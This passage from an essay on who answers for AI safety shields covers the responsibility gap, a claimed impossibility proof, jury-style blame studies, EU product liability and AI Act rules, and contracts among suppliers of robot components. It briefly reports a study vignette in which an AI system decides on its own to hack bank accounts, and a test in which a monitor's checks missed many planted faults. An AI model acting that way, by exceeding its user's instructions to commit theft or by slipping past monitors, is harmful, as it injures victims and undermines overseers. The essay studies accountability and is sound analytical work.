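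Designers of probabilistic shields foresee some harms precisely, because they set a threshold for the risk they accept. If a shield permits actions with a 1% risk and one of them ends in a crash, its designers cannot say that the crash was unforeseeable. They can only argue that the benefits justified the risk, which requires explaining why they chose 1%.

### The responsibility gap and its critics

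The best-known objection to holding designers responsible comes from the philosopher Andreas Matthias, who coined the term "responsibility gap" in 2004. As *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) summarises his argument, manufacturers are traditionally responsible for defects in their products, but a learning machine can act in ways its manufacturer cannot foresee. Society must then either ban such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of their actions. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes the same process as a loss of control, in which the conditions for fairly holding the designer responsible disappear as training takes over from the designer in shaping the system's behaviour.

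A conventional shield restores some of these conditions. Anyone can look up what its table permits at 1.1 m, and the designer does not need to predict what the network will do. For the harms in the specification and the conditions in the environment model, the designer has the control and foresight that Matthias worried would be lost. The objection still applies to harms that the specification omits, and to shields that depend on a language model's judgement, since their designers cannot fully predict them either.

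Other philosophers doubt that the gap is a serious problem. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, distinguish "fatalists" such as Matthias from "deflationists" such as Peter Königs, who believes that existing institutions can absorb the remaining uncertainty. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) goes further and calls the gap a "mirage". In this view, systems built on optimisation cannot stop optimising when a norm requires it, so they never had a share of responsibility that could go missing. Designers answer for the architecture, deployers for the setting in which they use the system, and operators for checking its output.

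*The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) would place responsibility entirely on the people who configure an agent's operating parameters. For a shield, that would include whoever sets its threshold.

These critics give good reasons for not assigning responsibility to the machine, but those reasons do not show that some person deserves all of it. If an oil leak that no inspection could have revealed causes a collision, it would be unfair to blame the designer, even though no machine is taking the designer's place. The gap may then be an accident for which nobody deserves blame.

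A company can still make the designer answerable for such accidents, because responsibility also serves to influence future decisions. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* argues that expecting to answer for a decision disciplines the person who makes it. A designer who will have to explain every collision has a reason to visit the warehouse, enter a cautious stopping distance and ask for a floor sensor. A shield also has a known maker and a recorded version, which makes it easier to identify who is responsible. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that the search for a responsible owner may be futile when autonomous agents act without an operator, and that responsibility may become too diffuse to have any effect.

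### A claimed proof that responsibility cannot be assigned

Tibebu and Shemtaga claim to have proved that, in some systems of people and AI agents, no acceptable division of responsibility exists. They require four things of any division:

- Only parties whose actions affected the outcome receive a share.
- No party's share exceeds the probability that it could have given to the outcome when it acted.
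- At least one share is larger than some minimum.
- The shares add up to 1.

The proof concerns systems in which people and AI agents influence each other in a loop. Each AI agent receives an autonomy score, which multiplies two numbers between 0 and 1. One measures how often the agent acts outside what its human supervisor would approve, and the other how far its beliefs are independent of the supervisor's. Let $\Lambda$ be the lowest score in the loop and $c$ the number of parties in the smallest loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that no party in the loop can foresee certain outcomes with a probability above $1 - \Lambda$. Since nobody outside the loop affects these outcomes, all the shares together amount to at most

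$$c\,(1 - \Lambda),$$

which is less than 1 if $\Lambda > 1 - 1/c$.

For example, the shop's refund agent and its supervisor respond to each other's messages, so $c = 2$ and the limit is 0.5. If both of the agent's numbers are 0.8, its score is 0.64. The shares then add up to at most 2 × 0.36 = 0.72, so at least 28% of the responsibility belongs to nobody.

The result does not apply to the crossing, where no person takes part in a loop with the robots. Tibebu and Shemtaga say that systems without such loops pose no problem, however autonomous their agents are. In the shop, the proof requires that nobody outside the loop affects the outcome, but the rule engine's designer is outside the loop and affects it by deciding which refunds the engine blocks. The proof therefore works only if the model leaves out the designer, whose responsibility is in question. The engine can also bring the system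 under the limit. If it blocks every action the supervisor would not approve, the agent's first number falls to zero, and so does its score.

The cap on each share is the weakest of the four requirements. Suppose one person knowingly takes a 1% risk of a crash, with no AI involved, and the crash happens. Under the cap, this person's share is at most 1%, and nobody else can take the other 99%. The requirements therefore conflict for any rare accident with few participants. Tibebu and Shemtaga also prove that an acceptable division exists whenever the autonomy score is below the limit, but their proof assumes that the foreseen probabilities add up to at least 1, which excludes most accidents.

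The claim that nobody in the loop can foresee the outcome is also doubtful. The proof shows that the parties have limited information about each other, and its conclusion that they cannot give the outcome a high probability rests on that. But people need little information to predict an outcome that was already likely.

Tibebu and Shemtaga tested the theorem on 3,000 randomly generated systems and say that this checks only whether their model is consistent, not whether it describes real systems. They also note that the impossibility disappears if a group as a whole can be causally connected to the outcome. Their theorem gives a reason to drop the cap or to hold groups responsible, but not to excuse the shield's designer.

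### Whom people blame

The people who judge an accident may not follow any of these arguments. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for a common pattern in which the human operator nearest an automated system can take the blame for its failure, even if they had little control. This protects the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company. Kroll and colleagues discuss this crash along with the loss of Air France flight 447 and the Chernobyl disaster. They argue that common approaches to AI safety, including guardrails and monitoring after deployment, tend to push responsibility onto front-line developers and users.

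In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases of accidental harm involving an AI system, such as a data loss and a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice. Each participant judged two of four cases and divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI system, its user and the system. Thirty-six percent of participants gave the AI system some of the fault. They then learned that the system is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and had to divide the fault again among the other three.

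In 27% to 73% of the judgements that had blamed the AI system, some of its share of the blame went to the victim or the user rather than the deployer. The range is wide because the result depends on how the researchers measured the shift. The experiment did not include a shield or its designer as a separate party, but it suggests that a juror may blame the worker who walked into the crossing if a court rules out blaming the network.

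*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five studies with British and American participants. In the basic story, a user tells an AI system to make money, and the system decides by itself to hack bank accounts. Participants rated the AI system's blame at 78 out of 100 and the user's at 45. When the user instead told the system to hack the accounts, the order reversed, and participants rated the AI system at 47 and the user at 87.

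Another study added the company that had developed the system. Participants considered the developer highly causal, although it was far removed from the theft. It made little difference whether the developer had skipped its security tests or had run them and ignored the results. This suggests that a designer who didn't know about the wet floor may not be excused because nobody tested on one. Adding the developer lowered the ratings of the user but left those of the AI system largely unchanged.

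The last study split the AI system into two components, a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out. When the system chose to hack the accounts, the user's blame was 28, compared with 50 when a similar group had read about a single system. The tool, which acted last, received more blame than the language model. Participants rated each party separately, so they could blame one more without blaming another less.

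A shield is also an additional component that acts after the network. People might therefore blame the shield more than the network, and the operator less than before, because the description of the system lists more parts. Carro and Lagnado did not test this, and their participants judged short written stories, not real accidents. Their results and those of Nguyen and colleagues describe how people assign blame, and those judgments may be wrong, for example when a jury blames the victim.

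The shield's designer can become a crumple zone too. A large warehouse company might buy its shield from a small supplier and blame the supplier's engineer after a collision. Amer and colleagues argue that people who oversee a system need enough information, time and authority to question, refuse or change it, and that blaming them after a failure does not show that they had these. An engineer who never saw the floor, received the stopping distance from the customer and could not delay the release did not really choose the shield's settings, so responsibility for them lies with the people who did.

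## Assigning legal duties for the shield

When two robots collide on a wet floor after starting 1.5 m from the crossing, nobody is responsible under the counterfactual check, but a court may still order somebody to pay. Much of product law imposes liability without fault, so an injured person has to prove that a defective product caused the harm but doesn't have to prove that anybody could have prevented it.

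The following case shows how the rules work. Company X supplies a shield and company Y supplies a steering network. Company Z builds both into warehouse robots, which it sells in the European Union. As in the earlier example of an agent update, Y releases version 2 of its network, which drives the robots at 3 m/s, and Z's robots install it. Nobody recomputes X's table, which assumes 2 m/s, so the shield brakes too late. Robot A hits robot B, whose load falls on a worker.

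### Who pays the injured worker

The worker's claim would fall under the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024). It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Older products stay under the 1985 directive.

Under the new directive, software is a product whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and developers of AI systems count as manufacturers. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. X, Y and Z can all be liable at once, and the worker may then claim the full amount from any of them.

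Z has the weakest defence. It is liable for the whole robot, including any defective components it integrated, and would be even if it had built the robots only for its own warehouse. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale, but not if the defect comes from software within its control, which includes another company's updates that it authorised or agreed to. If Z's contract allows Y to install new versions, Z has agreed to them. If Y installed version 2 against Z's instructions, Z can argue that it had no control, because merely making updates technically possible does not count as consent under the directive.

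X may be liable even though its shield did exactly what its table prescribed. When a product's purpose is to prevent damage, as with the directive's example of a smoke alarm, courts must take into account any failure to fulfil that purpose. Courts also consider how a company presents its product, so X weakens its position if it advertises its shield as working with any agent. X can defend itself by proving that the defect came from the design of Z's robot or from Z's instructions, for example an order for a shield that handles speeds up to 2 m/s.

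It is less clear whether X had to supply a new table. The directive creates no general duty to provide updates. However, a manufacturer cannot use the defence that a defect arose later if the defect is the lack of an update that was necessary for safety and within the manufacturer's control. The recitals, which explain the articles, discuss this rule mainly in relation to security vulnerabilities. Courts will have to decide whether the rule also applies when another company's update has made the old version unsafe.

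Courts must consider the foreseeable effects of products that people use together. Y could foresee that a change of speed would affect braking distances, although it would argue that a faster network is not defective in itself. Y has the same defence as X if Z's design or instructions caused the problem. If Y had published its network as free software outside any commercial activity, the worker could not claim against Y under the directive, but could still claim against Z.

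None of the three can rely on the unpredictability of learned behaviour. According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm. This closes much of the responsibility gap that Matthias described, at least for compensation. One defence resembles the foresight requirement in the moral argument about the shield's designer, but is stricter. A company escapes liability if the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time could not have revealed the defect, whatever the company itself knew. Anyone could have measured the speed of version 2, so the defence fails here. Member states may abolish this defence for certain kinds of products.

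The directive also reduces the worker's disadvantage from lacking technical knowledge. A court can order the companies to disclose relevant evidence, and it must presume a defect if they refuse or if the product lacks logging equipment that the law requires. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the worker only has to show that the product was likely defective or that the defect likely caused the harm. The companies can rebut these presumptions, but to do so they need the kind of decision log that investigators use to tell a code error from a wet floor.

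The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but it excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and data used even partly for them. The worker can claim for a broken arm and a broken private phone, but the warehouse's owner cannot claim for the pallets. The directive also does not cover purely financial loss, such as the money a shop loses when its language-model agent pays a wrong refund. Such claims depend on contracts and other national law.

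### When an update creates a new product

A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, becomes the manufacturer of the modified product. The rule covers software updates as well as new parts. For robots, the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), will set the test for a substantial modification when it starts to apply in January 2027.

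*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) summarises the idea behind such tests in EU product law. Roughly, a change made after the sale is substantial if it goes beyond what the first risk assessment covered, or makes the product more dangerous, and therefore calls for extra safeguards. Version 2 more than doubles the stopping distance and needs a new shield table, so it probably qualifies unless Z's risk assessment already covered 3 m/s.

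If Z agreed to the update, Z remains the manufacturer and cannot argue that the defect came later. If Y acted outside Z's control, Y may become the manufacturer of the whole modified robot, and Y avoids liability only for damage related to parts that the update did not affect. Z could then argue that its original robot was safe. In either case, a new ten-year period for claims begins. An older robot could also come under the new directive, because a substantially modified product counts as new from the moment of the change.

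### Duties before any harm

The EU's AI Act regulates systems before they cause harm and does not determine who compensates an injured worker. It can still affect liability, because a court must presume that a product is defective if it violates mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred.

The Act's strictest duties apply to high-risk systems. Article 15 requires these systems to be robust against errors and faults, including those in their surroundings, and mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this. A shield with a sensible fallback fits that description. Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system, override it and stop it in a safe state. A shield is a program, so it does not satisfy this duty. A person also cannot review a choice between Go and Brake every 0.1 s, so human oversight of the robots has to concern slower decisions,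 such as whether to release them or halt the fleet after an alarm.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems on the market before these dates are generally covered only if their design later changes significantly. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, describes the Act as applying in part.

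The same amendment removed robots from the direct reach of most of the Act. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, a manufacturer in principle no longer needs one assessment of its AI safety component under the AI Act and another of the complete machine. The requirements that the Commission must carry over include those on robustness, human oversight, logging and monitoring after sale. The list does not include Article 25, which divides duties among the companies in a supply chain, so Z and its suppliers will have to rely on the Machinery Regulation's own rules to divide those duties.

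The amendment also defines a safety component as one that is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or whose failure endangers them. X's shield fits the first half of this definition almost exactly. But the high-risk rules cover only AI systems, and a table that a program computed from a hand-written model may not be one. Y's network fits the second half, since a bad driving decision can injure people. Y could reply that the network's failures endanger nobody while the shield works, and the definition does not settle whether to judge a component with or without its safeguards. According to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems*, the Commission's draft guidelines make clear that the term has its own meaning in the AI Act, so a shield could be a safety component under one law and not under another.

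### Who becomes the provider

The AI Act still applies directly to medical devices, so its supply-chain rules would matter if X, Y and Z made hospital equipment. The Act places most duties on the provider, which is normally the company that sells the system under its own name, here Z. Under Article 25, a third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider, and the modified system needs a new assessment. A change does not count as substantial if the provider planned for it in the first assessment. Providers can therefore influence how many later updates need a new assessment by choosing how wide a range of changes the first one covers.

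Schnurr describes a hospital where one vendor's system estimates the risk of an operation and passes its score to another vendor's system, which uses it to set alarm thresholds after surgery. The first vendor recalibrates its system on newer patients, as its approved plan allows, and the scores become more accurate for elderly patients. The alarm system was validated on a different distribution of scores, so it may now miss patients whose condition is getting worse. Neither vendor has necessarily made a substantial modification, but the combined system has become riskier.

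The same problem arises with Y's update and X's shield. Schnurr asks how to allocate responsibility in such cases and calls for guidance, which the EU's AI Office was still preparing in June 2026. Article 25 also leaves unclear whether a supplier that updates its component remotely has modified the whole system or only its own part.

Changing the shield can also change who counts as the provider. Schnurr proposes that the guidelines list the kinds of change that may affect a system's risk, including new filters and altered safety thresholds. Under that approach, a hospital that raised a shield's permitted risk from 1% to 5% might become the provider.

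Under the amended Article 25, the original provider is no longer the provider of the modified system but must help the new one by sharing technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and by giving access for testing. It has no such duty if it clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Separately, the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. The amendment added fines for breaking either rule. In Z's case, such an agreement could have required Y to report the new speed before releasing version 2.

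### A single answerable company, or changes approved in advance

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 would cover Z only if Z built self-driving cars for the road. Every authorised vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, a company responsible for how the vehicle drives itself and for keeping it safe and lawful. The regulator can fine this company or withdraw the authorisation. The person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for the way the car drove itself. This protects people from becoming moral crumple zones, although the immunity would not cover the safety driver of an unauthorised test car like Uber's. Victims can claim from the vehicle's insurer under a separate 2018 law, and the insurer can recover the money from whoever was at fault.

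If Z were the authorised entity, it would have to answer to the regulator for Y's update, whatever its contract with Y said. This is simple for the public and the regulator, but the Act does not divide the costs between Z and its suppliers. The government planned to bring the whole scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

Under American medical-device law, manufacturers normally need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for changes that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since an amendment in 2022, they can submit a predetermined change control plan with the original application. Under the FDA's guidance for AI software, finalised in December 2024, the plan should describe the planned changes, set out a protocol for developing and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has approved the plan, the manufacturer can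 make those changes without a new application, but any other significant change still needs one.

Such a plan would suit shields because a shield's assumptions mark the limits for safe updates. Z's plan could allow any new network that drives at no more than 2 m/s on the same brakes, provided it passes the technical update gates for agents. Version 2 would fall outside the plan, so Z would need a new shield and a new application before using it. The plan would have caught the problem in the crossing, where the assumption is a single number. In the hospital, the first vendor followed its plan and the harm arose in another company's system, so a plan must also cover effects on connected components. Even a good plan determines only which changes need permission, and compensation falls under other law.

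### What the companies should agree

The product liability directive prevents contracts from reducing what the companies owe the worker. Contracts can still influence how X, Y and Z share the cost, since a company that has paid may seek repayment from the others under national law. If X is a small enterprise, Z may waive its right to repayment from X. This would protect a small shield supplier from claims by a large customer, but only if X secures the waiver in the contract.

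A contract should also close the responsibility void that divided work on a shield can create. *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) proposes a runtime assurance contract, a formal policy that names an accountable role and an owner of the fallback. The policy requires that the named person have enough time to respond before the deadline. An approval covers only the versions the reviewer saw, so it lapses if a component changes before the action. Under such a rule, Z's approval of the robots would have lapsed when version 2 arrived.

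Zabolotnii's tests also show why the contract should list what the monitor measures. When another company's language model wrote 124 test cases without seeing the checks, the checks let through 35 of the 79 planted faults, because the rules can respond only to faults that a check detects. The cases were artificial, so the rate does not apply to warehouses, but a warehouse monitor can fail for the same reason. Without a speed check, it would not have detected version 2.

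Z has most of the duties in the table below because it knows the site, can keep the robots parked and is liable to the worker in most versions of the case. X and Y keep the duties that depend on knowledge only they have.

| Duty | Owner | What the contract should fix |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Z | A signed list of the harms that the shield must prevent and those it does not cover; X reports any rule that it cannot enforce |
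| Environment model | X | Every assumption with its number, such as 2 m/s and a stopping distance of 1.0 m; Y vouches for the figures on its network, and Z for those on floors and brakes |
| Assumption monitoring | Z | Which assumptions the monitor measures, who receives the alarms, and that person's authority to stop the robots |
| Fallback | X | An action for every state in which the shield knows no safe one; Z confirms that the action is suitable for the site |
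| Revalidation after updates | Z | Y announces each new version and keeps the old one available; X checks its table against the new version; no robot runs the new version until Z's release manager approves it |
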